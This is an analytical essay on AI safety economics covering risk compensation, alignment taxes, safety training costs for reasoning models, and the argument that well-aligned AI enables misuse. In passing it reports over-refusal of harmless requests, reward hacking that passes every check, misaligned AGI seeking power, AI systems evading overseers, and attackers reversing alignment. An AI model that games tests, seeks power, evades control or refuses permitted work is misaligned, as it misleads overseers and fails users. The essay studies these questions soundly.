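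A safety advance that cut the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% would therefore make disaster about four times as likely, because the states would now use a version they had considered too dangerous. Even if researchers cut its risk to 5%, the race would end in disaster about 5% of the time, slightly more often than when the technology was at its most dangerous.

These figures apply if the states settle on the calmest behaviour that neither would want to abandon alone, but real states might do worse. Stafford and colleagues found the same general pattern in versions of the model with more than two competitors and in versions where a disaster harmed mainly the state that caused it.

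Making a dangerous technology safer is more likely to reduce the total risk when states hate each other, because they deploy it anyway. States on better terms hold back, and a safety improvement can lead them to deploy it. Even so, better relations never raise the lowest risk the states can reach. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh with a similar pattern, in which two firms can race forever if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high.

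Stafford and colleagues also found that a state that has fallen behind can be more reckless than one level with its rival. This happens when enmity is high and the laggard still has a reasonable chance of winning with its inferior technology. If it is too far behind, it gives up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result with human players. After ChatGPT's launch, Google was behind in chatbots but still a capable competitor, although a company that loses a product race usually has less to fear than a state that loses an arms race.

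Stafford and colleagues concluded that it is sometimes better for safety researchers to withhold a small advance until further work has made the technology much safer. They also suggested that researchers might do more good by improving a weaker version of the technology, so that states choose it over a more powerful and dangerous one. They had weapons in mind and didn't claim that sharing safety research is always harmful. Their advice is harder to apply to RLHF, because a company that needs the method to sell its products won't wait for outside researchers to finish it.

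### A single developer

Risk compensation doesn't require a race. The following example is an illustration and doesn't come from any of these papers. A developer chooses how capable to make its AI, x, and gains x if nothing goes wrong. Better safety methods have a higher quality, s. The chance of an accident is x/s, and an accident wipes out the gain. The developer therefore maximises

x(1 − x/s).

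This value changes with capability at a rate of 1 − 2x/s, which is zero at the best choice, x = s/2. The chance of an accident is then (s/2)/s, or 50%, however good the safety methods are. If s doubles from 1 to 2, capability doubles from 0.5 to 1 and the developer's expected gain doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, while the accident risk stays the same. If misuse grows in proportion to capability, it doubles too, so total harm rises even though the safety research worked as intended.

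Now suppose the developer can't raise capability above 0.6, perhaps because it lacks computing power or a regulator forbids it. When s rises from 1 to 2, capability rises only from 0.5 to 0.6, accident risk falls to 0.6/2, or 30%, and misuse grows by 20%. A developer that ignores accidents would choose 0.6 whether s is 1 or 2.

| Developer | Choice and accident risk when s = 1 | Choice and accident risk when s = 2 |
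|---|---|---|
| Takes accidents into account, no limit on capability | x = 0.5, risk 50% | x = 1, risk 50% |
| Takes accidents into account, limit of 0.6 | x = 0.5, risk 50% | x = 0.6, risk 30% |
| Ignores accidents, limit of 0.6 | x = 0.6, risk 60% | x = 0.6, risk 30% |

The careless developer starts out more dangerous, but safety research reduces its accident risk the most because it was never holding back on capability. The same happens under this limit if the developer counts only half of an accident's cost. Without the limit, such a developer would choose twice as much capability as one that counted the full cost, so it already wants capability above 0.6 when s is 1.

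Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, analysed a more general case in which the accident could be an existential catastrophe. He let S stand for the amount of safety work, C for capability, and k for how much better the developer considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The developer maximises

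e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

The developer's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. If k is zero, the chance of survival is always 1/e, or about 37%, so the developer's response exactly offsets any safety work. If k is positive, which Trammell considers more typical, safety work can make catastrophe more likely. The table shows this for k = 1, with capability limited to 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival |
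|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 3 | 83% |

The first safety improvements do harm because they lead the developer to deploy something it otherwise wouldn't have. Once capability reaches its limit, further safety work reduces the danger. Trammell thinks aviation followed this pattern. If flights still crashed as often as those of the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. But after air travel became common, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight.

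The developer is acting rationally, because its expected payoff rises from each row of the table to the next, even as the chance of survival falls. Other people face the same danger but may receive much less of the benefit. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "dangerous valley problem", in which better alignment can make a system safe enough for its developer to deploy but not safe enough for society to benefit.

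In Trammell's model, a developer that believes researchers have done twice as much safety work as they have will choose too much capability. If k is zero and there is no limit, the chance of survival falls from 37% to about 14%. Trammell therefore recommends work that seems less effective than it is, other things being equal. A commenter on his post suggests a more practical version of this advice, which is to tell people when a safety measure achieves less than they think.

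### Evidence from cars, motor racing and aircraft

Economists often call risk compensation the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. According to Trammell, the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR motor racing. But he notes that many studies in other fields, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's work, found little or no compensation. He concludes that the effect is usually only partial, because researchers usually find that safety efforts have at least some benefit.

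Trammell warns against concluding that risk compensation doesn't exist. Drivers would take more care if governments banned seat belts and every steering wheel had a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest. Compensation may also take years to appear, since drivers have to notice that their cars have become safer and speed limits change slowly, so a study that ends too early would miss it. The delay is also a benefit, because accidents are less likely until people adjust.

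Trammell attributes the differences between fields to how much people gain from taking more risk. A racing driver who goes slightly faster is much more likely to win. An airline that flew as recklessly as possible would save its passengers only a little money and a few minutes, so it has little reason to fly more dangerously when aircraft become safer. Heroin now kills fewer people than alcohol, but by the same reasoning, Trammell thinks that if it became exactly as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular and eventually kill more.

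An AI company competing for a very large market has more in common with the racing driver than with the airline. But drivers risk their own lives, while much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on people outside the company, so evidence from cars is a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which a disaster takes away only the risk-takers' own benefits. That may be realistic for a faulty product that ruins its maker, but not for a catastrophe that kills bystanders.

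### How much the risk restrains AI developers

Trammell gave RLHF as a possible example of risk compensation. RLHF makes a model more reliable, so some companies may feel comfortable releasing a more capable one. This differs from the claim that RLHF itself increased capability. Trammell's example fits Schulman's account of OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT, but one decision is not enough evidence to tell whether the extra releases did more harm than the better behaviour prevented.

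A commenter on Trammell's post doubted that the theory applied to AI in 2024. Compensation requires "meaningful restraint", the commenter's term for developers holding back a lot because they worry about safety, and the commenter saw no sign of it. If developers are already moving as fast as they can, better safety methods reduce the danger without speeding them up. Trammell largely agreed about the situation at the time, but expected restraint to become more common once AI systems promised enormous benefits along with large risks.

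The commenter's objection is weaker now because, by 2026, OpenAI had held back releases over alignment faults. If a developer is withholding a model because it misbehaves, it will probably release the model sooner once researchers fix the fault. Whether the fix increases total risk then depends on how much danger remains and how much more capable the released model is.

Safety progress can backfire in this way only if a developer sees the risk, stands to lose enough from it to care, and is holding back because of it. If any of these conditions fails, the developer will already be building whatever its money and computing power allow, and better safety methods will make its systems less prone to accidents. Misuse is different because a company that carefully avoids accidents may still lose little from fraud, so it has less reason to limit a capability that fraudsters find useful.

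Safety research can also change how developers see the risk. The same commenter argued that much technical work helps people agree on how dangerous AI systems are and how well particular precautions work. Such agreement matters because, if many developers are holding back, the one least worried about the danger is likely to go ahead first. Trammell recommended testing models to correct developers who underestimate the risk, and combining better safety methods with policies that cap capability. In the illustration with one developer, a safety advance that would otherwise have no effect on the probability of an accident cuts it by 20 percentage points when capability is capped at 0.6.

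## Alignment that pays for itself, 2022 to 2026

A developer that isn't slowed by fear of accidents may still adopt an alignment method because customers like the result. Critics of RLHF saw this commercial appeal as a harmful side effect. From 2022, some people working on alignment presented it as an advantage, because companies would use safer methods without laws or persuasion.

### What an alignment tax consists of

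Late in 2022, Jan Leike divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is any ability a model loses through alignment. A development tax is what the developer spends on researchers, computing and human raters. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release.

Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT had cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of this effort doesn't depend on the model's size, so the same work would add only 0.5% to 2% to the cost of a model ten times as expensive, though he expected companies to spend more on aligning larger models. The delay had already shrunk from about nine months for GPT-3 to about three, because OpenAI could reuse much of its data and code.

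Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra computing an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers for 10% of tasks and one for the rest, its computing use is

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3

times the original, a tax of 30%. Leike's own figure was 40%, but a reader pointed out that the unaligned model would have written one of the four answers anyway.

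Leike thought that even a 10% alignment tax might be too much for a company selling access to a model, because customers can easily switch to a rival. OpenAI had launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and attracted more users, though Leike acknowledged that the products also differed in other ways.

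Leike considered the performance tax of training models to follow instructions strongly negative for most uses. In other words, the training made models more useful, because a pretrained model hasn't been trained to help. But he added that the tests in which people preferred InstructGPT didn't measure the drawbacks of content restrictions, such as refusals of legitimate requests. A product that gains customers by following instructions can still lose some because of these restrictions.

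### From a cost to a competitive advantage

In 2023 the researcher and writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a company would have to solve alignment to win the race to artificial general intelligence. He doubted that anyone would let a company release a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. He compared the likely reaction to the start of the Covid pandemic, when the United States went from apparent indifference to lockdowns within weeks. He expected it to be clumsy but strong enough to obstruct a release unless the developer could convincingly show that its system was safe. Even without fears of extinction, a company could hardly sell a model across the economy if it couldn't stop the model from breaking the law.

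This gives companies a reason to fund alignment only while public pressure lasts, and political priorities can change. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance tried to shift attention from AI safety to AI opportunity. Companies under public pressure also benefit from producing evidence that reassures people, which may be cheaper than building a safe system.

A reference article by markovial and Dakara describes an alignment tax of zero as the best case, because developers would then have no reason to deploy an unaligned system. In September 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argued that a negative tax would be even better. With a tax of zero, a careless developer has no reason to reject the safer method, but also no reason to adopt it. If the safer method also makes a better product, a developer that ignores it will lose customers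 to rivals.

AE Studio's main example was RLHF. All the leading laboratories used it to some degree, probably because they couldn't compete without it rather than because they feared human extinction. Another example was rewarding a model for each good step of its reasoning instead of only for the final answer. AE Studio credited this with making OpenAI's o1 models both more capable and harder to jailbreak, but a reader replied that OpenAI had never confirmed using it for o1.

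AE Studio had also surveyed more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. Most disagreed that nobody should do alignment research that has "some probability" of advancing capabilities. Another reader pointed out that the probability could be tiny, so even a very cautious researcher might disagree. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how much acceleration researchers would accept.

In 2025 AE Studio made this argument to American policymakers. It suggested that alignment might follow the same path as solar power, whose cost had fallen from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and proposed government funding for neglected approaches. It also cited Georgetown, a conservative Texas city that had switched to renewable energy because the price was lower and more stable. But a solar panel produces clean electricity regardless of why its owner bought it, and a meter measures the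 output, whereas a company buying an AI system can't as easily check whether it is safe.

AE Studio listed ten studies as evidence that alignment methods improve performance. In one of them, Lin and colleagues found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions, and tested ways to limit the loss. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), such mitigations reduce the loss but don't eliminate it. A smaller loss makes an alignment method easier to adopt, but it doesn't give a careless developer a reason to want the method.

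### When a careless developer would choose the safer method

AE Studio's argument works only if developers can't get the better product without the added safety. With RLHF they can, by telling raters to put helpfulness first, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. AE Studio accepted that many techniques help with safety only if developers use them for that purpose, but it hoped researchers would discover others that necessarily improve both safety and the product.

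The method must also be a better investment than the alternatives. Suppose $1 million spent on an alignment method brings in $3 million, while the same sum spent on ordinary product work brings in $5 million. The alignment method pays for itself, but a developer that has only $1 million and doesn't care about safety will choose the product work.

Critics raised a more basic objection, that a method can make AI more useful without making a safe system easier to build than a dangerous one. An illustration with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a dangerous superintelligent system is 10 years away and a safe one is 14 years away. If a method saves a years of work on the safe system and b years on the dangerous one, the dangerous one arrives first by

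(14 − a) − (10 − b) = 4 − (a − b) years.

If a safe system would arrive four years after a dangerous one, a method that saves two years on both leaves the gap at four years and brings the danger two years closer. The safe system arrives first only if the time the method saves on it exceeds the time saved on the dangerous one by more than four years. Customer demand for the method doesn't change this calculation, except that customers' money may speed up both systems.

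AE Studio agreed that more useful alignment research doesn't by itself make safe systems easier to build than unsafe ones. It replied that companies were rushing ahead anyway, and that a method offering both safety and capability would draw them away from methods that offered similar capability without the safety.

This reply is convincing if developers must choose between two equally powerful methods, because choosing the safer one then doesn't speed anyone up. If they can use both, the alignment method adds to the other's gains and everyone moves faster. RLHF resembles the second case, because developers have mostly added it to other improvements, such as larger models and better data. AE Studio's reply also treats the pace of AI as roughly fixed, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that alignment gives companies a competitive edge.

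### Which safety properties improve with scale

A reader of AE Studio's 2025 proposal asked whether the government could tell alignment research from capability research that companies had relabelled to win subsidies. This would be difficult. Ren and colleagues had found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with models' general capability, and many were also correlated with the computing used to train the models. For example, the correlation between training computing and scores for good conversation was 79.8%.

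The same pattern appeared in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI on work they can't fully judge. Two question sets that researchers often use in this field had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% with capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that many of the field's methods were general improvements in question answering, presented as safety work.

Tests of ethics gave mixed results. More capable models were much better at recognising everyday moral considerations, with a correlation of 82.2% between capability and score. But they tended to behave worse in text-based adventure games that measured harmful and power-seeking choices, where the correlation was −49.9%. Scores on tests of social bias correlated only weakly with capability, in either direction.

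Properties that worsen as models become more capable need separate work, and someone needs a reason to pay for it. The correlations don't show whether customers would pay. Training models for conversation can also harm calibration, which users would want. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error, which measures misplaced confidence, was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models.

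### Whether safety training makes reasoning models worse

Alignment training improved large models' performance in several of Anthropic's tests in 2021 and 2022. Later studies found that it greatly reduced the performance of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They used two sets of responses, one with a short, fixed line of reasoning and a refusal, and another with longer reasoning.

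The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model's average accuracy on mathematics and science fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% it had scored before its reasoning training. The safety training took only ten minutes on eight processors, so the computing part of what Leike calls the development tax was tiny, but the performance tax was very large.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the examples did damage because other models or people had written them. They first had the model being trained reword the examples. The table's reasoning scores are averages over each study's own tests, so they aren't comparable between the two studies.

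| Study and safety examples | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, short refusals | 63.4% | 32.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, longer reasoning | 63.4% | 56.3% | 60.4% | 30.8% |
| Xie and colleagues, short refusals | 57.8% | 18.5% | 55.1% | 1.2% |
| Xie and colleagues, short refusals reworded by the model | 57.8% | 48.7% | 55.1% | 1.9% |

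Rewording recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy. It helped less with a second set of examples, where accuracy rose only from 40.7% to 44.1%. Xie and colleagues also found that as few as 10 examples could make the model refuse effectively, which suggests that it could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

If refusing requires so little new knowledge, a developer may not need to change much of the model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. For a grid of parameters with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary training can change all 16.8 million numbers. The smallest LoRA correction multiplies a column of 4,096 numbers by a row of 4,096, so it has only

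4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192

numbers to learn, or about 0.05% as many. Corrections of this kind made three reasoning models about as safe as full training did, with little or no loss of reasoning. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also recommends LoRA, treating the lost ability as something the model forgets when it learns to be safe.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't test jailbreaks, and LoRA no longer worked well when they tried to protect instruction following instead of reasoning. Their theory is that a complex skill such as reasoning can tolerate a slightly oversized correction better than a simpler skill can. A developer of ordinary chatbots therefore can't count on the same result.

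Researchers at Meta and elsewhere trained two models for safety and ability together, teaching them to recover when their reasoning had started badly (Peng, Chen et al., 2025, *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*). Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the method raised safety scores by an average of 12.3% on openly harmful requests and 21% on jailbreaks. It also made the models more helpful with harmless requests and preserved their mathematical ability, probably partly because three-fifths of the training questions were mathematical.

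Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, went further and claimed to have effectively eliminated the tax. At each training step, their method works out how the safety examples and the reasoning examples would each change the model. If the two changes conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that opposes the reasoning change:

s′ = s − [min(0, s·r) / (r·r)] × r,

where s is the safety change, r is the reasoning change and the dot measures how far they point the same way. If s = (−0.6, 0.8) and r = (1, 0), then s·r = −0.6 and the corrected change is (0, 0.8). The model keeps the part of the safety lesson that doesn't affect reasoning. The guarantee is exact only for very small steps, so some loss can still build up.

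In practice, the models lost little capability. Average scores on mathematics, programming and general knowledge rose from 45.9% to 47.4% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5% to 64.8% in one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% in one with 14 billion. A 671-billion-parameter model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

However, the method made the models refuse too many harmless requests. When such requests resembled harmful ones, the original model refused 4.7% of them and the trained model 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%, still nearly five times the original rate. The 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning scores also appear to come from the version that refused more often, since the safety scores match. Ordinary requests rarely look so suspicious, but a doctor asking about poisons might often be refused.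 The alignment tax now consisted mostly of these refusals, the kind of problem Leike had seen with DALL·E 2, rather than lower reasoning scores.

These studies suggest that a careful developer can make a reasoning model much safer with only a small loss in reasoning ability. They offer little evidence of a negative tax, because the gains were small and inconsistent. Peng and colleagues' method is a partial exception, since it both improved safety and reduced needless refusals. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes another approach, in which developers add synthetic text to the data a model first learns from. This had only a marginal effect on general capabilities and required no new algorithm, which makes it easier to adopt.

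### Who gains from each technique

Michael Nielsen's concept of market-supplied safety covers safety work that companies fund in their own interest. Its reach depends on who benefits from a technique and whether customers can see that it works. Instruction following is the clearest case. Customers benefit directly and notice at once when a model doesn't follow their instructions, so even a developer with no interest in safety will fund this work.

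Customers also benefit from honesty, but they can reward it only when they can see it. A law firm will notice when a model invents a court case, but it is less likely to notice when a model agrees with a weak argument. The lawyer who made the argument may even like the answer. Customers will probably pay well for factual accuracy and less for honesty that is unwelcome or hard to check.

Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well without doing what its developer wanted. Developers have a strong reason to prevent it when it spoils the product, as it did with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. But if a programming model learned to cheat in ways that pass every test the developer and customer run, as it might, the developer would see no commercial reason to fix it.

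Refusals mostly protect people other than the customer, such as the target of a fraud. Companies benefit by avoiding scandals and lawsuits, while customers mainly notice needless refusals. The market should therefore reward making refusals more accurate more than it rewards making them more frequent. In some fields it may not reward refusals at all, as Kimi K3's compliance with hacking requests suggests.

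Monitoring can serve both commercial and safety purposes. Customers who let an AI system act for them want to know if it strays from its task. One of AE Studio's readers proposed having such systems think through the consequences of each important action before taking it. A company would want this check to catch useless or expensive actions, so the market would pay for most of it. Extending it to ethical consequences would take only slightly longer. Companies have less reason to pay for staff who look for rare, dangerous requests, because the people this work protects are mostly not customers.

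The table sums up these incentives. It is an inference from who benefits, not a measurement of what companies spend.

| Technique | Who gains most | What the market will probably fund | What it will probably neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Customers | Nearly all of it | Requests that harm others |
| Honesty | Customers and people who rely on their work | Fewer factual errors | Unwelcome truths and lies that are hard to detect |
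| Prevention of reward hacking | Developers and customers | Fixes for visible faults | Cheating that passes every check |
| Refusals | People outside the sale | Avoiding scandals and needless refusals | Protection that costs sales |
| Monitoring | Customers, developers and outsiders | Catching errors and costly actions | Watching for rare disasters |

Leike pointed out one use for which alignment doesn't have to pay for itself. When a company uses AI to do alignment research, the system isn't competing for customers, so a large performance tax may be acceptable. Suppose that the alignment work for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget without any tax. A tax of 1,000% would raise the cost to

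1% × (1 + 10) = 11%

of the budget. Delay would still matter, because if alignment research fell behind, developers would have to slow down or pause together, which Leike expected to be very difficult.

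## The argument that successful alignment makes misuse worse, 2023 to 2026

Some critics reject the assumption behind the debate over alignment taxes, that people would be safer if every company aligned its systems well. They accept that alignment research may succeed, but think success would create its own danger, because a very capable system that obeys its operators gives them power over everyone else.

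Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung developed this critique in the journal *Philosophical Studies* in 2025 as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI). If developers fail to align AGI, it may take power from humanity, and if they succeed, the people who control it may use it to do the same.

### The three premises

The first premise is that a misaligned AGI might seize power. The usual argument is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AGI would have reason to seek them whatever its ultimate goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two objections, one of them from a 2024 paper by Sharadin, which argues that extreme power may serve a goal no better than moderate power and that overpowering humanity would have downsides. They reply that the downsides would be small for a system far more capable than people, and that there is always more to gain when a goal has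 no natural limit, such as maximising pleasure.

The other objection is that training may produce a collection of habits instead of a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that training selects habits for their usefulness, and seeking power is often useful. They also expect any system worth calling AGI to be able to plan. They consider the argument credible but think establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. Even without that evidence they would not feel safe, and they compare misaligned AGI to superintelligent aliens on their way to Earth with unknown intentions.

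The second premise is that aligned AGI would give its controllers unprecedented power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung build on the philosopher Simon Friederich, who pointed out in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want. A small group with a monopoly on such a system could take over covertly or manipulate a population into accepting its rule. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that anyone could be trusted with that much power. Giving more people access wouldn't remove the danger, since any of them could try to subjugate the rest.

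Obedience matters because dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse an order. Friederich compared an AGI aligned with a political leader to an army that puts the leader's wishes above the rules meant to constrain the leader. A country could pass laws about how its leader may use AGI, but the AGI would not resist a leader who ignored them.

The third premise is that intentional misuse on this scale needs an obedient system, because setting up a dictatorship takes too many steps to entrust to an unreliable one. The premise is weaker for a single act of destruction, for which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think partial alignment might be enough.

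Friederich also argued that the two dangers develop differently over time. The risk from misaligned AGI is greatest at the start and nearly disappears once developers know how to align it. The risk from aligned AGI lasts as long as the technology does, because operators can change their minds and new operators can replace them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misaligned AGI carries a one-off 20% risk of catastrophe and aligned AGI a 1% risk every year. The chance of catastrophe from aligned AGI after t years is

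1 − 0.99ᵗ,

which passes 20% in year 23 and reaches about 40% after 50 years. But if society learned to cut the annual risk by a tenth each year, the total would stay below 10% however long people kept using AGI. Friederich's claim that luck would almost surely run out therefore assumes that institutions don't keep improving.

### Why it is a tradeoff

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the dilemma may be avoidable. Alignment comes in degrees, so it may be possible to align AGI well enough to prevent an AI takeover without making it a good tool for a tyrant.

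Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system shares its operators' current goals, while a dynamically aligned one adjusts when those goals change. If a government built an AGI to defend the country and a later ruler wanted to turn it against the citizens, a dynamically aligned system would follow, but a statically aligned one would not. The statically aligned system would also ignore legitimate changes of policy, so it would become misaligned over time. They leave open which kind RLHF produces. Training a model to follow new instructions looks dynamic, but raters also teach it a fixed set of preferences.

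An AGI that pursued its own stable goals would probably succeed in resisting misuse if that were one of them, but it would also be more dangerous if its goals were wrong. A passive AGI is less likely to seize power, but it can't refuse anyone. This tradeoff doesn't apply to the AI agents now on sale, which attackers can manipulate more easily than chatbots and which can carry out a harmful task unsupervised.

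The increase in misuse that comes with a given reduction in takeover risk therefore depends on the technique, who can apply it and what restrains them. This is why Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the tradeoff an empirical matter that depends on context.

### Which techniques add to misuse

People who make this argument think the best-known alignment techniques probably add to misuse. RLHF and its relatives, such as direct preference optimisation and constitutional AI, let whoever trains a model choose how it behaves. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, for example to make it more honest, and the reverse change makes it less honest. Both methods give people detailed control that works equally well for bad purposes.

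Corrigibility, a common goal in safety research, has the same weakness. A corrigible system lets people correct it if its goals turn out to be wrong. Unless it can tell who has the right to correct it, it will also accept new goals from someone who wants to cause a catastrophe.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by an AI system's designers the most straightforward case, though most discussion of misuse concerns customers. Designers have full access to the system and know how to change it, and a government or an employer could force them to do so. The two therefore want safety tests to cover misuse by designers and by people who steal a model, and technical alignment papers to include a short assessment of malicious uses.

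They are more hopeful about robustness research, which helps misusers less directly, although nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system that started with bad goals. They also favour research on AI control, which studies how to use a system safely even if it is trying to evade its overseers. Control methods could draw on information about who is using a system and how. But an unscrupulous operator might use the same methods to get work out of a system that didn't share his aims, so control research may not avoid the tradeoff entirely.

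Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung prefer social measures because these can reduce both dangers together. Examples include easing competition between developers, independent risk assessments before release, legal liability for harm and identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing. More government money for alignment research wouldn't reduce both, because it would fund the techniques that create the tradeoff. These classifications rest on reasoning about a few techniques, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter necessarily speculative.

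### The alignment paradox

In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, West and Aydin (2024) separately claim that better alignment may make a model easier to turn against the values it was taught. To behave well, a model has to distinguish good behaviour from bad. The more cleanly training separates that distinction from everything else the model has learned, the more easily an adversary may be able to reverse it while leaving the model's other abilities intact.

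Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung attribute the danger of misuse to training that makes a model helpful and controllable, and they see harmlessness training as offsetting it. If West and Aydin are right, harmlessness training could itself add to the danger, because it sharpens the distinction that an attacker reverses.

People can easily strip refusals from open-weight models. This is consistent with West and Aydin's claim that good alignment is easier to undo than poor alignment, but it shows only that attackers can undo alignment. Researchers could test the claim by giving copies of one model increasing amounts of harmlessness training and measuring how much effort it takes to reverse each copy's training. If the claim is right, the effort will fall as the amount of training rises. Even then, the most heavily trained copy might be no more dangerous after an attack than a model that had never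 learned to refuse. West and Aydin present their article as opinion and call for systematic research on the question.

### Nielsen on power

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that people worry too much about whether humans or machines will be in control. He thinks the basic danger is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would confer, whoever used it. He defines ASI as a system that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks and can act in the physical world.

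Nielsen's argument relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, the idea that some undiscovered technology could destroy civilisation. He worries most about a "recipe for ruin", his term for such a technology that is also cheap and easy to make. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and scientists who had been working towards mirror life publicly abandoned it in 2024. An ASI could find such dangers much faster than people do. It could not easily learn only harmless things, because a deep understanding of nature has both good and bad uses. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped produce semiconductors and modern medicine, but also nuclear weapons.

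Nielsen thinks recipes for ruin very likely exist, but accepts that he can't prove it. He says an acquaintance he respects finds the idea extremely unlikely, and he attributes the disagreement to their different backgrounds. If no such recipes exist, ASI could still give a few people dangerous power, but the case against widespread access would be much weaker.

He also argues that guardrails, the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, are unstable because they depend on people agreeing about what is too dangerous to reveal. He says armies, companies and open-source developers won't agree. Understanding nature, in his view, is a clear goal that experiments can check.

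Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, illustrates this with Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute. Its developers left out of its training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, and the model then did very badly when asked to generate viruses that infect people. But they released the model openly and warned that further training might get around this safeguard. Doctors have a good reason to want that training, because gene therapies use modified viruses to carry genes into patients' cells, so the pressure to remove a safeguard can come from medicine as well as from terrorists.

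Nielsen compares aligning a powerful AI system to making matches "safe." Societies control fire mainly by changing what surrounds the match, with building codes, better materials, alarms and fire services. According to one estimate he cites, the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014, about five times the $55 billion it lost to fires. He calls this kind of protection external alignment and thinks AI will need much more of it. Manufacturers did also make matches themselves safer, by developing ones that light only on a prepared surface. These safety matches prevent accidents but not arson, and Nielsen's critique implies roughly the same about well-aligned AI, that it prevents accidents but not deliberate misuse.

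### Market-supplied safety

Nielsen argues that companies supply safety well when a failure quickly and visibly hurts their customers. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen roughly 50-fold in 50 years. Markets do badly when harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. He expects many of ASI's dangers to have both features.

He places most technical alignment work on the market's side. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to post racist abuse on Twitter in 2016. He believes its failure helped give OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to develop methods such as RLHF. This probably explains why companies adopted RLHF better than it explains why researchers invented it, since Christiano had proposed training on human evaluations in 2015 for reasons that had little to do with offensive chatbots.

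Nielsen argues that alignment makes AI acceptable to customers, governments and the media, which brings in money and speeds up development. He says dangerous capabilities then build up unnoticed inside the models while the institutions that might contain them fall behind. He therefore advises people to avoid work that companies will pay for anyway and to strengthen governance and defences outside those companies. He believes many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. He finds Christiano's defence of RLHF thoughtful but unconvincing.

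His advice is easier to defend than his accusation. If companies will pay for alignment work anyway, one more researcher adds little safety, which is a good reason for her to work on something more neglected. But she also does little to speed up the race, so there is little reason to blame her for it.

### Nielsen's objections to his own argument

Nielsen added a postscript in June 2025 criticising his own essay. Some readers had thought he opposed controlling ASI at all. In reply, he compared alignment to arm strength for a swimmer who has weak arms and hopes to reach the Olympics. She needs stronger arms, but if she trains nothing else she will become a worse swimmer. In his view, alignment is likewise one part of making ASI safe, and people have mistaken it for the whole.

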